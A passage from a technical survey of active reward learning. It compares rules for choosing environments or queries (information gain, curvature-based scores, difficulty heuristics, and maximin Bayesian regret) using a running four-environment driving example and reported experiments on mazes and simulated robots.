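4. In each candidate environment, the learner takes each particle in turn as the true reward, simulates the designer's answer, and works out what its belief and entropy would be after that answer.
5. The learner averages these entropies, subtracts the average from the current entropy, and proposes the environment with the largest fall.

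The learner starts with a uniform belief. In the joint mode, each update treats the new proxy as independent of the earlier ones, so the first environment counts as evidence again in every round. Because a designer usually gets the new proxy by revising the last one, this could make the learner overconfident.

A designer may also find that she needs a feature nobody included. Her earlier proxies have no weight for it, so the learner can't continue from its current belief. It infers the weights again from all the proxies it has received, with the extra feature added.

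One shortcut that makes the gain easier to compute is for the learner to look only one answer ahead, although He and Dragan acknowledge that planning several rounds could help. The loss may be modest if the designer's answers are independent given the true weights. In that case, the gain from two environments together is never larger than the sum of their separate gains, so no pair is useful only in combination. The learner may still start with an environment that doesn't belong to the best pair.

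The learner takes the other shortcut when it simulates the designer's answer. The designer model allows for mistakes, so the learner should average over many proxies she might write, but it assumes she would write exactly the true weights. It still treats the answer as noisy when it updates the belief. He and Dragan found that this shortcut works well in practice.

The second shortcut can distort the scores. It doesn't change the gain in C. In D, a simulated designer who wants the car to pass never holds it back by mistake, so the learner expects to settle the question 95% of the time. The entropy after the answer averages 0.04 bits, so the gain is 0.29 − 0.04, or about 0.24 bits instead of 0.14. Environment C still scores higher here, but the shortcut favours environments that could rule out an unlikely possibility.

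Planning takes most of the time. With 500 particles and 64 candidates, the learner must plan 32,000 trajectories, which takes about three and a half minutes at 158 trajectories a second. He and Dragan report about four minutes per proposal. A learner that proposes new environments has to plan again after each answer, whereas Mindermann and colleagues' learner plans in advance for its one environment.

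Both samples limit what the learner can find. A random draw of 64 environments has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the most informative 5%, but only about a 47% chance of including one of the top 1%. A possibility with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 500 particles about 61% of the time, and the learner would then see no gain in an environment that tests for it. Plain resampling only copies existing particles, so a possibility that drops out of the set does not come back.

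A larger budget would help, and so would using the budget better. Bajgar and colleagues estimate each candidate's gain by simulating demonstrations. They sample rewards from the belief, simulate the expert's trajectory under each, and compare the trajectory's probability under that reward with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. Their first version ran the same number of simulations for every candidate. A later version ran more for candidates whose gain seemed high or was still uncertain, and it matched the first version's results with about half the budget. The candidates in their experiments were starting squares in a gridworld, but the method can also choose the dynamics.

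### Searching for the environment and the question together

Random sampling becomes less effective when an environment has many adjustable parts. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for a good environment instead. Its learner asks the person to compare two trajectories, so it has to find both an environment and a pair of trajectories to show in it, which it does with one search inside another.

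The inner search looks for the most informative pair of trajectories in a fixed environment. The learner samples reward weights from its belief and keeps the ones that differ most in direction. For each, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones. It then computes the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and returns the pair with the highest gain. Optimising the two trajectories directly tends to get stuck on mediocre solutions, because the gain has many local peaks.

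The outer search varies the environment. Each test requires a full inner search, so the learner can test only a limited number of environments. Tung and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the environments tested so far, then uses the model to predict the gain in untested ones and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The learner next tests the environment where the predicted gain plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest, so it tries both promising environments and ones unlike any it has tested. After the last test, it shows the person the best pair it found.

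The search can change a different part of the environment in each task. In a simulated moon landing, it can change the strength of the wind, and for a delivery robot, the surface of the streets along the shortest route, for example by treating an asphalt road as grass. In a third task, a robot arm carries coffee across a table, and the search can move the objects on the table. Describing a layout of seven kinds of object on a 4-by-4 grid takes 112 yes-or-no entries, too many for Bayesian optimisation to handle well. Tung and colleagues therefore train a neural network to compress each layout into 20 numbers, then search over those.

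The inner search only considers trajectories that are best under some sampled reward. In A, both possible closeness weights make the car pass, so the two trajectories are identical and comparing them gives no information. In C, one weight makes the car pass and the other makes it hold back, so the learner has a useful pair to show. Comparing two inferior manoeuvres can be informative even on an open road, as an earlier example showed, but Tung and colleagues' learner would not find such a pair, so it has to change the road instead.

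The learner's sample of weights can also miss rare possibilities. In D, the learner has a trajectory that holds back only if passing is worth −20 in at least one draw. Ten draws include such a case 40% of the time, and fifty do 92% of the time. Keeping the most varied weights helps only if the sample includes the unusual one. Tung and colleagues name computing time as a limitation and suggest testing several environments in parallel.

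### Curvature as information

Neither method has a guarantee on the quality of the final reward. Villin and colleagues give one for a learner that picks environments from a finite set and asks an expert for demonstrations in them. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert earns the small bonus for varied behaviour described earlier, and that the learner knows the size of that bonus.

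Their measure of information comes from the optimal value function, which gives the highest total reward, including the bonus, that an expert with weights v can expect in an environment M. The function's slope with respect to a weight is the amount of the corresponding feature that the expert collects. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, therefore measures how much her behaviour changes when the weight changes. If a small change in a weight would alter her behaviour a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weight. If the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations reveals anything about it.

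In the four-environment example, the curvature with respect to the closeness weight in C is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert passes. It is 0.5 if the weight is 2, which makes her equally likely to pass or hold back, and 0.21 if the weight is 1 or 3. The curvature is zero in A and B, so they score nothing under this measure too.

With several weights, the curvature is a matrix, which also records how the weights interact. The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used to get the information collected so far. It then scores each environment by how much it would add relative to that total. Suppose the learner has collected 10 units of information about the closeness weight and 1 unit about the weight on cones. It can choose between two environments:

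| Environment | Adds on closeness | Adds on cones | Ratios to what it has | Largest ratio | Log-determinant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Y | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.28 |

The main rule in Villin and colleagues' theory scores each environment by its largest ratio and chooses X. In their experiments, they instead add up the logarithms of 1 plus each ratio, which chooses Y. For matrices in general, this sum is the logarithm of the determinant of I + C^(−1/2) K C^(−1/2), where C is the information collected so far, K is the curvature of the candidate environment and I is the identity matrix. If the belief were a normal distribution with C as its inverse covariance, half of this score would exactly equal the fall in entropy. The log-determinant score therefore approximates information gain without using particles. It worked best among the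 rules they compared, and their guarantee covers it.

But the curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. In D, the curvature with respect to the worth of passing is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21 if passing is worth +1, and practically zero if it is worth −20, because the expert would almost never pass. A bad early estimate can therefore lead to bad choices of environment. Villin and colleagues begin with a warm-up, in which the learner uses each environment in turn, and have it choose by score once its estimate is close enough to the truth for the curvatures to be about right.

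The guarantee has three steps.

- **From an error in the weights to regret.** A small error in the weights costs little, because behaviour that is nearly optimal loses almost nothing. The regret in an environment grows with the square of the error, multiplied by the curvature there.
- **From information to error.** Demonstrations reduce the error most in the directions where the learner has collected the most information. The regret in any environment is therefore at most its largest ratio times a statistical error term, which shrinks as each request brings more demonstrations.
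- **From the selection rule to small ratios.** The logarithm of the determinant of the collected information can grow only slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of identifiable weights times log k after k rounds. The average gain per round therefore falls roughly as 1/k. The learner always picks the environment with the largest ratio, so no other environment can have much left to teach.

Together, these steps bound the worst regret in any environment the learner could choose from, but not in other environments. After n rounds, the bound is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate depends on the number of identifiable weights but not on the number of environments, which affects only the length of the warm-up. The bound holds only if the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and the learner doesn't ask for too many demonstrations at once. Beyond a certain number per round,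 extra demonstrations no longer improve the bound.

If a learner uses the environments in turn throughout, the corresponding bound grows with the number of environments, so active choice has the better guarantee only if there are more environments than identifiable weights. Most of Villin and colleagues' tests don't meet this condition. One group had 10 environments and 100 state–action pairs, each with its own weight, and probably far more than 10 of those weights are identifiable. Active choice still did better in the most varied of these sets, so the theorem can't explain that result.

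The learner also can't compute how long the warm-up needs to be, since that depends on the true weights. In the experiments, it took a third of the rounds. Skipping it gave better results in the most varied sets, which suggests that the theory is too conservative. The rule takes little computation because it reuses the behaviour the learner has already computed while estimating the reward, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has to solve new planning problems to choose each environment, and the number of problems grows every round.

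In a maze task, the rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked the way to every goal. There, the expert wandered at random through the open squares, so the learner could infer that none of those squares was better than another.

### Information about the weights or about the best policy

The methods above all aim to learn the reward weights, but a learner may not need to know every weight. If the car will never meet a gap as tight as the one in C, the closeness weight has no effect on how it drives, and the 0.47 bits are useless. A rule could instead select environments for information that would change what the agent does.

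*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person. The robot doesn't know what she likes, but it can ask her to rate a food. It has time for only four moves, which is enough to reach a cherry by either of two routes, one passing an apple and the other some corn, but not enough to reach a pear. To learn her whole reward function, the robot would ask about all four foods, but to choose a route it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, because both routes include the cherry and neither reaches the pear.

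Information directed reward learning, a method from Lindner and colleagues, chooses questions to learn about differences in return, the total reward a policy earns. The learner samples several reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question whose answer should tell it most about that difference. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons for not trying to identify the best policy directly. Tracking a probability for every possible policy takes too much computation, and finding out which of two policies is better has little value if they are almost equally good.

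This rule takes the stakes into account. If the belief is normally distributed, the most uncertain difference is the one with the largest variance. The worth of passing has a variance of 1 in C and 0.95 × 0.05 × 21², or about 21, in D. A learner that applied the same idea across environments would choose D first, although D has less than a third of C's information gain about the weights.

Lindner and colleagues compared the two targets in simulations where a program rated the agent's behaviour. In one task, a swimming robot had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the policy from their method had a regret of 2.4, against 13.3 for a rule that sought information about the reward everywhere. That rule asked about every part of the corridor, while their method concentrated on the parts its current policies could reach. The reward their method learned was not necessarily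 more accurate overall. In a simple driving task, the difference between the two was small. Their method was also slower, taking about 40 hours in the swimming task, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. A version that updated its candidate policies only once took about 20 hours and still did better than the simpler rules.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents two rules for choosing demonstrations. Reward-EIG chooses them for what they would reveal about the reward, and PAC-EIG for what they would reveal about whether the current policy makes mistakes. For each state and alternative action, PAC-EIG sorts the loss from following the policy into none, small or large, and values a demonstration by how much it would reveal about these labels. Once the learner knows that one action is better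 than another in some state, PAC-EIG places no value on learning by how much.

PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee that the policy will eventually be "probably approximately correct", meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If no policy meets this standard yet, there must be a state where the current one has a real chance of making a costly mistake. The expert would act differently there depending on whether it is a mistake, so watching her yields at least

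δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

of information, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and γ is the discount factor. The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so dividing it by this minimum limits the expected number of demonstrations.

The limit is extremely loose. For a grid with 100 states and four actions, with β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it exceeds a trillion demonstrations. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with two possible starting squares, a weighted version of PAC-EIG reached the same ε and δ after about 50 demonstrations. This version gave more weight to the states its policy visits often. Unweighted PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG in that test, so the improvement over Reward-EIG came from the weighting.

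When the agent could start anywhere in an 8-by-8 grid, the rules for the two targets did about equally well on both measures. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that learning the reward and learning to act well are closely related when every starting square matters. The same argument suggests that the two targets should become more similar as the reward has to work in more environments, because more of its weights then affect some decision.

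To aim for the best policy, the learner must also know where that policy will run. Lindner and colleagues designed their method for a single environment and warn that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises. They suggest looking for rewards that lead to good policies across a distribution of environments. The ideal objective of He and Dragan has this form, but to pursue it the learner would need at least a rough description of the environments where the policy will run.

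## How does a learner pick environments by difficulty or expected failure?

The rules in the last section choose the environments where the learner expects to learn most. An engineer testing a new car would probably look instead for roads where it is likely to drive badly. Researchers have built selection rules on this idea in two ways, and both could be called choosing by difficulty. In the first, a person writes a formula for what makes a road hard, such as how close the other vehicles are, and a program ranks roads by it. In the second, the learner uses its belief about the true reward to estimate how much reward the car would lose on each road. The two methods can give completely different rankings. A crowded road may rank as hard under the formula even though the car has only one way to drive there and so would lose little reward. The expected loss may be larger on a nearly empty road,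 if the best way to drive there depends on a reward weight the learner does not yet know.

### Difficulty as a formula

He and Dragan observe that merging tends to be harder when other vehicles and cones are close to the car. They turn this into a difficulty score:

difficulty = Σ 1/d(vehicle) + Σ 1/d(cone)

Each vehicle or cone adds 1/d to the score, where d is its distance from the car in metres, so a vehicle 10 metres away adds 0.1 and one 5 metres away adds 0.2. In both the development set and the deployment set, a few environments score far above the rest. He and Dragan expect these rare environments to be very useful for designing a reward, but a random draw seldom includes them. They therefore compared their information rule with a designer who takes the highest-scoring environments first, which they regard as common practice.

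Environment B in the earlier example was dense traffic with one feasible path. Suppose it has vehicles at 4 and 5 metres and cones at 5 and 8 metres. Its score is 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.775, more than four times the score of any of the other three. A learner using this formula therefore picks B, where every reward function produces the same behaviour, so it learns nothing from the designer's answer.

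The score has this weakness because it describes the road and not the reward. A proxy reward that the designer tuned on one dense scene may handle other dense scenes well. In He and Dragan's tests, the score led to scenes full of close interactions, but the car drove through them without failing, probably because earlier rounds of reward design had already dealt with such scenes.

The chosen environments were also repetitive. The ranking does not depend on the designer's answers, so it stays the same in every round. Since the environments differ only in where four objects start, those ranked just below the top one are likely to be near-copies of it, perhaps with one cone a step further away.

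The formula also involves judgments that may be wrong. It gives a vehicle 10 metres behind in the far lane the same weight as one 10 metres ahead in the target lane, and a cone the same weight as a vehicle at the same distance. Whoever writes the formula has to decide in advance what makes driving go wrong, which is close to what a reward designer finds hard to state.

### Difficulty as expected loss

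Kleine Buening and colleagues derive difficulty from the learner's belief instead. Let V(π; v, M) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in environment M if the true weights are v. The learner doesn't know v, so it averages the regret of π over its belief:

BR(π, M) = E[ max V(π′; v, M) − V(π; v, M) ]

The maximum runs over all policies π′, and E averages over v. This average is the Bayesian regret. The selection rule then looks for the environment

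max over M of ( min over π of BR(π, M) )

For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest average loss. It then picks the environment where that loss is largest. This criterion is called maximin Bayesian regret.

The inner step lets the learner act as well as its belief allows, so any remaining regret comes only from not knowing the true reward. An environment's score is therefore how much the learner would expect to gain there from being told the true weights before it acted. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information.

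In environment C, passing is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and holding back is worth 0. Passing has a regret of 1 if it is worth −1, and holding back has a regret of 1 if passing is worth +1. The Bayesian regret is therefore 0.5 for either action.

In environment D, passing is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise. A car that passes has a Bayesian regret of 0.05 × 20 = 1. In 95% of cases, a car that holds back gives up a gain of 1, so its regret is 0.95. Holding back is slightly better, so D scores 0.95.

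A and B score zero because passing is best in A under every reward the learner considers possible, and B offers no choice. The table adds distances for all four environments, again with invented numbers, and shows the three scores side by side.

| Environment | Objects nearby | Difficulty score | Information gain (bits) | Smallest Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicles at 40 and 50 m | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
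| B | Vehicles at 4 and 5 m, cones at 5 and 8 m | 0.775 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Vehicles at 10 and 40 m | 0.125 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| D | Cones at 8 and 20 m | 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

The difficulty score picks B, information gain picks C and regret picks D.

The first term in the formula for BR doesn't depend on π, so in the inner step, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the best policy for the average reward. In D, the average reward for passing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the car holds back.

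In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' gridworld, a robot that planned with the average reward treated lava as harmless. The regret rule uses this weakness to choose maps. On a map where the shortest route crosses lava, the robot would take that route and lose a lot of reward if lava turned out to be bad, so the map gets a high score and the learner asks about it.

### What zero regret guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximin regret reaches zero, optimising the average reward produces optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. If the average regret is zero in the worst environment, it is zero in all of them. Because regret is never negative, it must then be zero for every reward that still has some probability. The policy for the average reward is therefore optimal under all of these rewards, including the true one.

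The last step assumes that the learner has not ruled out the true reward. A learner that works from a sample of rewards can rule it out by accident. If no sampled reward made passing worth −20 in D, that environment would score zero.

The guarantee covers only the environments in the set. It also does not limit the number of demonstrations needed to reach zero. Villin and colleagues tried to provide such a limit with the curvature-based rule described earlier.

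### Why impossible environments score near zero

Regret is the difference between what the car earns and the most any policy could earn on the same road, so it is zero on a road where every policy crashes. A rule that looked for the lowest earnings would pick such roads. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the expert can generally solve the environments their rule chooses, whereas randomly placed walls can shut the expert in.

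In one test, they deliberately included an environment in which the agent could not move. The set of 20 also contained another uninformative environment and one very similar to the environment the learner always began with. Over five runs, the regret-based learner consistently avoided all three.

The argument is exact only when the agent's choices make no difference, as in B. In a maze whose walls block every goal, the agent can still move around, and the learner doesn't know where the goals are. If the learner thinks that some reachable squares might be goals, it expects the agent to lose reward by walking to the wrong one, so the maze has a positive score. The score falls to zero only once the learner knows that the reachable squares all give the same reward.

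An unsolvable maze can also be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such mazes yield no information at all. In Villin and colleagues' maze task, the expert's wandering showed that no open square was better than another. Kleine Buening and colleagues' learner could draw the same conclusion, because they use a similar model of the expert, in which she takes equally good actions equally often. This conclusion would be less safe with a real person, who may give up or act oddly when she can't complete the task.

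### The algorithm for small worlds

Kleine Buening and colleagues built two algorithms around the rule. ED-BIRL, short for environment design for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, works in worlds small enough to list every state. The learner uses an exponential model of the expert to combine all demonstrations so far, from every environment, into a belief about the reward function, and samples reward functions from that belief. It then finds the environment with the highest maximin regret, asks the expert for a demonstration there, and repeats.

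This explains how the learner in the maze example found all three goals after three mazes. Once it has seen the expert walk to one goal, it knows what to do in any maze where that goal is nearest, so it has little regret left in those mazes. It is still unsure where to go in mazes where the known goal is hard to reach. In each round, the chosen maze forced the expert to visit a goal the learner hadn't yet located.

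Scoring every possible maze would take too long, because the number of layouts grows exponentially with the number of squares. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a shortcut for when the learner can set the dynamics of each state separately. The learner keeps a table of long-run values for each sampled reward and one for the average reward. In each state in turn, it picks the dynamics that maximize the gap between the value of the best action under each sampled reward, averaged over the sample, and the value of the best action under the average reward. It then updates the tables and goes through the states again until the values settle.

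In one test, a world had 50 states with 15 options each, which makes more than 10⁵⁸ possible environments. With the shortcut, one sweep compares only 750 options. The result is approximate because the learner maximises the regret of each state in turn, not the regret from the start of the task.

### The algorithm for continuous control

A simulated robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for tables, and the learner can't easily draw samples from a belief. The second algorithm, ED-AIRL, replaces the belief with an ensemble, a collection of separate estimates. It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to imitate the expert while a classifier learns to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's. The classifier contains a reward function, which the learner extracts at the end.

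When the learner has demonstrations from several environments, it trains one classifier per environment. All the classifiers share a reward that depends only on the state, and each has its own potential-shaping term. The shaping terms capture what is specific to each environment, so the shared reward is more likely to transfer to new environments.

After k environments, the learner has a separate reward estimate from each environment and a joint estimate from all of them. It treats the separate estimates as equally likely to be the true reward. In each candidate environment, it finds the best policy for the joint estimate and measures how much this policy loses under each separate estimate. It then picks the environment with the largest total loss.

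The ensemble only loosely resembles a belief. If no environment so far has contained lava, none of the separate estimates contains any evidence about it, and they may disagree about it only by accident. Some of the disagreement is also training noise, since Kleine Buening and colleagues found the reward estimates unstable. At its first choice, the learner has only one separate estimate, and the joint estimate comes from the same demonstrations. The two may differ slightly, which is enough to discard environments where behaviour makes no difference but gives little other guidance.

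The learner also has to put the estimates on a common scale. Multiplying every weight in an estimate by ten leaves behaviour unchanged but makes regret ten times larger, so an estimate with large weights would otherwise dominate the total. Kleine Buening and colleagues rescale each estimate by its minimum and maximum.

Most of the computation goes into policy optimisations, each of which trains a policy from start to finish with reinforcement learning. Scoring one candidate environment takes k + 1 of them, one for the joint estimate and one for each of the k separate estimates, so the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. In the tests on simulated robots, the learner used five environments. The first was fixed, and the learner scored five candidates for each of the other four, which took 5 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 70 policy optimisations for selection alone. A run took between half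 a day and a full day on one machine. In a continuous maze, with ten environments and ten candidates each time, the same calculation gives 540 policy optimisations.

He and Dragan's information rule makes far more plans for each proposal but finishes in minutes, because each plan covers only ten time steps and the planner has an exact model of how the vehicles move. Most of this difference in computing time comes from the tasks, not from the choice between information and regret. Even on the same problem, the regret rule takes more computation than Villin and colleagues' information rule, which reuses existing policies.

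### Regret between pairs of trajectories

Regret can also guide the choice of question within one environment. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show a person two paths and ask which she prefers. They argue against learning the reward function's weights for their own sake, because different weights can lead to the same path. When they drew 3,000 sets of weights at random in a driving simulation, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting driving clustered around a few values.

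Their method describes behaviour by a cost, which the robot minimises, instead of a reward. The regret of path P under weights w is a ratio:

r(P, w) = (cost of P under w) / (lowest possible cost under w)

A ratio of 1 means that P is optimal for w. To score a pair of candidate weights, the learner finds the best path for each and computes that path's ratio under the other's weights. It adds the two ratios and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates. The highest-scoring pair consists of two plausible rewards for which planning with the wrong one would produce a bad path. In the driving tests, the learner planned the best paths for 200 sampled weights in advance, giving it 40,000 pairs to choose from.

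A ratio doesn't work in the four-environment example because the best available reward is sometimes zero, but the learner can use differences in reward instead. In C, confusing the two candidates loses 1 in either direction, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. In D, holding back when passing is fine loses 1, and passing when it is dangerous loses 20. The score is 0.95 × 0.05 × 21, or about 1, so this rule also picks D.

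The scores from the two regret rules diverge as the possible loss grows. If the bad outcome in D were worth −200 instead of −20, the pair score would rise to about 9.5, but the smallest Bayesian regret would stay at 0.95, because the car can hold back and lose only the chance of a small gain. A learner using the pair score would therefore tend to ask about disasters that a car planning with the average reward would already avoid.

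Paths that differ a lot in cost are easier for a person to compare. In the driving simulation, a simulated user picked the better path with an average probability of 0.94 when Wilde and colleagues' rule chose the pairs. The probability was 0.84 with a rule that sought information about the weights, even though that rule was designed to produce easy questions.

Wilde and colleagues also compared the two rules by how much worse the learned path was than the best path, over 200 simulated runs of ten questions each. With four driving features, the rules ended up about equally good, although the information rule had learned the weights more accurately. With more features, the regret rule's typical error was close to zero by the eighth question, while the information rule stopped improving after the sixth and ended with a median error of about 5%. In a mobile robot task with 19 weights to learn,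 the regret rule found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. No people took part, so the comparison depends on how well the simulated user's mistakes match a real person's.

Wilde and colleagues also tested whether good behaviour in one environment predicts good behaviour in another. They took 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and measured how the car drove in the original scene and in five others where the other vehicle started in a different position. The path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. This supports judging a learner by its behaviour, at least when the new scenes resemble the old one.

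For the mobile robot, neither error predicted anything. The robot's features recorded which areas of a building its route passed through, so learning a good route between two points revealed nothing about other areas. Asking better questions in one environment did not help the robot, because a single environment limits what can be learned, just as a thousand demonstrations in one maze reveal only one goal.

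### Averages or worst cases

Both regret rules weigh losses by their probability. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead uses the value at risk, the loss that a policy stays within with a chosen probability α. The learner takes the best policy for its most probable reward and computes that policy's value at risk in every state. It then asks the person about the state where the value at risk is highest, and stops when the policy's value at risk falls below a safety threshold.

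The choice of α can determine which environment the learner asks about next. In the example's environment D, the most probable reward makes the car pass, and the car loses 20 with a probability of 5%. In C, it loses 1 with a probability of 50%, whichever candidate it follows. At α = 0.99, the value at risk is 20 in D and 1 in C, so the learner asks about D. At α = 0.9, the value at risk is still 1 in C but falls to 0 in D, because the car loses nothing there in 95% of cases, so the learner asks about C.

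### The case for each rule

The best argument for regret is that it depends on how much reward is at stake. The designer's answer about D carries less information than her answer about C, but it increases the car's expected reward more. Suppose the car drives one of these roads once after she answers, and she errs as often as in the earlier example. Before she answers, the car's expected reward is zero in either environment. Her answer about C raises it to 0.38, and her answer about D raises it to 0.84.

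Regret also ignores weights that never affect a decision in the set. But because the rule selects the single worst environment, it doesn't account for how often the car will meet each one. If the car met ten gaps like C for every pair of cones like D, it would lose 5 in total from its ignorance about the gaps and 0.95 from its ignorance about the cones, but the rule would still select the cones first.

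Choosing questions by information gain favours those whose answers may be useful later. If the development set contains only open roads like the one in the merging example, the maximin regret is zero and a regret-based learner has no further questions to ask. An information-based learner can still ask the designer to compare two inferior manoeuvres there, and what it learns about the car-feature weight would matter if the car met a narrow gap after deployment. The argument for information gain is strongest when the deployment set contains situations that the development set lacks.

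The two rules also become more alike as the learner's belief narrows. Take an agent that earns the small bonus for varied behaviour, so that its best achievable reward is a smooth function of the weights. For a narrow belief, the smallest Bayesian regret in an environment is then approximately

½ · trace( K Σ )

where K is the curvature from Villin and colleagues' method, Σ is the covariance matrix of the belief, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single weight, this is half the curvature times the variance. If the covariance is proportional to the inverse of the information collected so far, the formula adds up the ratios that Villin and colleagues compute for each environment. They tested this sum as a selection rule, and it did about as well as their log-determinant score. The choice between regret and information therefore matters most early on, and in cases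 like D, where the learner gives a small probability to something very different from what it expects.

The best argument for a difficulty score is that it doesn't depend on a belief about the reward. The other two rules, regret and information gain, can only find failures that some reward in the belief would predict. If the designer forgot a feature, as Alice forgot overnight flights, every candidate reward ignores it, and neither rule directs the learner towards it. A scene with a high difficulty score still shows a person how the car behaves in a difficult situation, and that person may notice something missing from the reward. A program can also compute the score for every development environment before the designer has answered any questions, without planning any trajectories.

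A difficulty score could also be used to shortlist environments for another rule. He and Dragan draw their 64 candidates at random, and they suggest that a heuristic could choose them instead. This would save planning time, but the shortlist could leave out the environments that the second rule would pick. In the example, B and D have the highest difficulty scores, so an information rule choosing from a shortlist of those two could not pick C.

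## When do chosen environments beat random ones?

The computation needed to score candidate environments can take most of a day in some tasks, so a selection rule is worth using only if it beats faster ways of choosing. The fastest is to keep questioning the person in one fixed environment. Domain randomisation draws each environment at random from a range of settings, and a round-robin cycles through a list of environments.

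Domain randomisation can work well for training robots by reinforcement learning, because a program can easily practise in thousands of random simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect it to be wasteful in reward learning, where every new environment takes up a person's time and the learner usually gets only a few rounds. In experiments with mazes, simulated robots and small artificial worlds, chosen environments did far better than random ones on some tasks and only as well on others.

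### Goals that random mazes miss

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared the regret rule with fixed and random mazes in the three-goal maze. Each learner got two demonstrations in each of three mazes and used the same inference method, so only the mazes differed. The regret rule found all three goals. A learner that saw the same maze every time found only the nearest goal. A learner that saw random mazes, in which each tile received an obstacle with probability 0.3, also failed to find all three, and on a second layout it found just one.

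Some random mazes shut the expert in, but this only partly explains the failure. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated the test with eight random mazes, keeping the top left corner free of obstacles so that the expert could always get out. The learner trained on them still missed some of the goals. The expert kept walking to the goal in the top right, so the demonstrations repeated one another. A maze sends her elsewhere only if its walls make that goal hard to reach and leave another within reach, and probably few random layouts do both. This evidence comes from a few illustrated runs, not averages over many.

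The same researchers measured losses averaged over five randomly generated base worlds with 50 states each. The learner could alter the dynamics of the base world within limits, and it saw one demonstration in each of ten rounds. They then tested the learned reward in 500 new environments. The regret rule had a lower loss than random choice or a fixed environment in every round. It also did slightly better on the base world, although the learner with the fixed environment had seen all its demonstrations there.

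### Simulated robots

For continuous control, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a maze with continuous movement and four simulated robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". They made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 separate ones for testing. The mazes differed in their walls, and the robot environments differed in gravity and the robot's body. Each learner received 50 demonstrations in total. With the regret rule or random choice, these came from ten mazes or five robot environments, and with a fixed environment all 50 came from that one environment. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward in every test environment. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to the expert.

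| Task | Regret rule | Random choice | Fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, over five runs for the maze and ten for the robots. Given these errors, the regret rule's gains are less certain than the averages suggest. The rule beat random choice by 18 points in the maze, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and by 16 points in Swimmer, about 1.2 times. Its leads were clearer in the environments available for demonstrations, at roughly two standard errors in both tasks. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice scored slightly higher on the test environments, but the differences were well within the noise.

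The gain from using several environments instead of one follows a different pattern. In Hopper, random choice beat the fixed environment by 22 points, almost four standard errors. In the continuous maze, the gain was one point. So in Hopper the learner needed variety of almost any kind, while in the maze the choice of environments mattered.

This difference probably comes from what changes between environments. The agent in the maze has to collect targets, in any order. From a fixed maze, the learner inferred a reward for collecting them in the order the expert happened to use, which was right, middle, left. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, this reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. The regret rule led to a reward that favoured no particular order. A demonstration corrects the mistake only if a wall is in the right place to change the expert's route. Gravity and body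 measurements, by contrast, change the robot's movement a little in every case, so each environment may teach the learner much the same thing.

Random choice also used some of its rounds on uninformative or near-duplicate mazes. A learner that picks nine more mazes at random gets, on average, one or two of the three such mazes that the regret rule avoided.

Choosing environments well does not help much if the learner can't infer a reward reliably. In Ant, every reward learner did worse than random behaviour, while behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward, scored 69. In Swimmer, behavioural cloning scored 130, far above the regret rule's 69. The expert's way of swimming worked under all the variations of gravity and body shape, so the robot didn't need a reward that transfers.

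### Even and uneven sets of environments

If random choice fails when useful environments are rare, the advantage of a selection rule should depend on the set it chooses from. Villin and colleagues tested this with sets of ten artificial environments, each with 20 states and five actions. They treated two environments as equivalent if both leave the same part of the reward undetermined, no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

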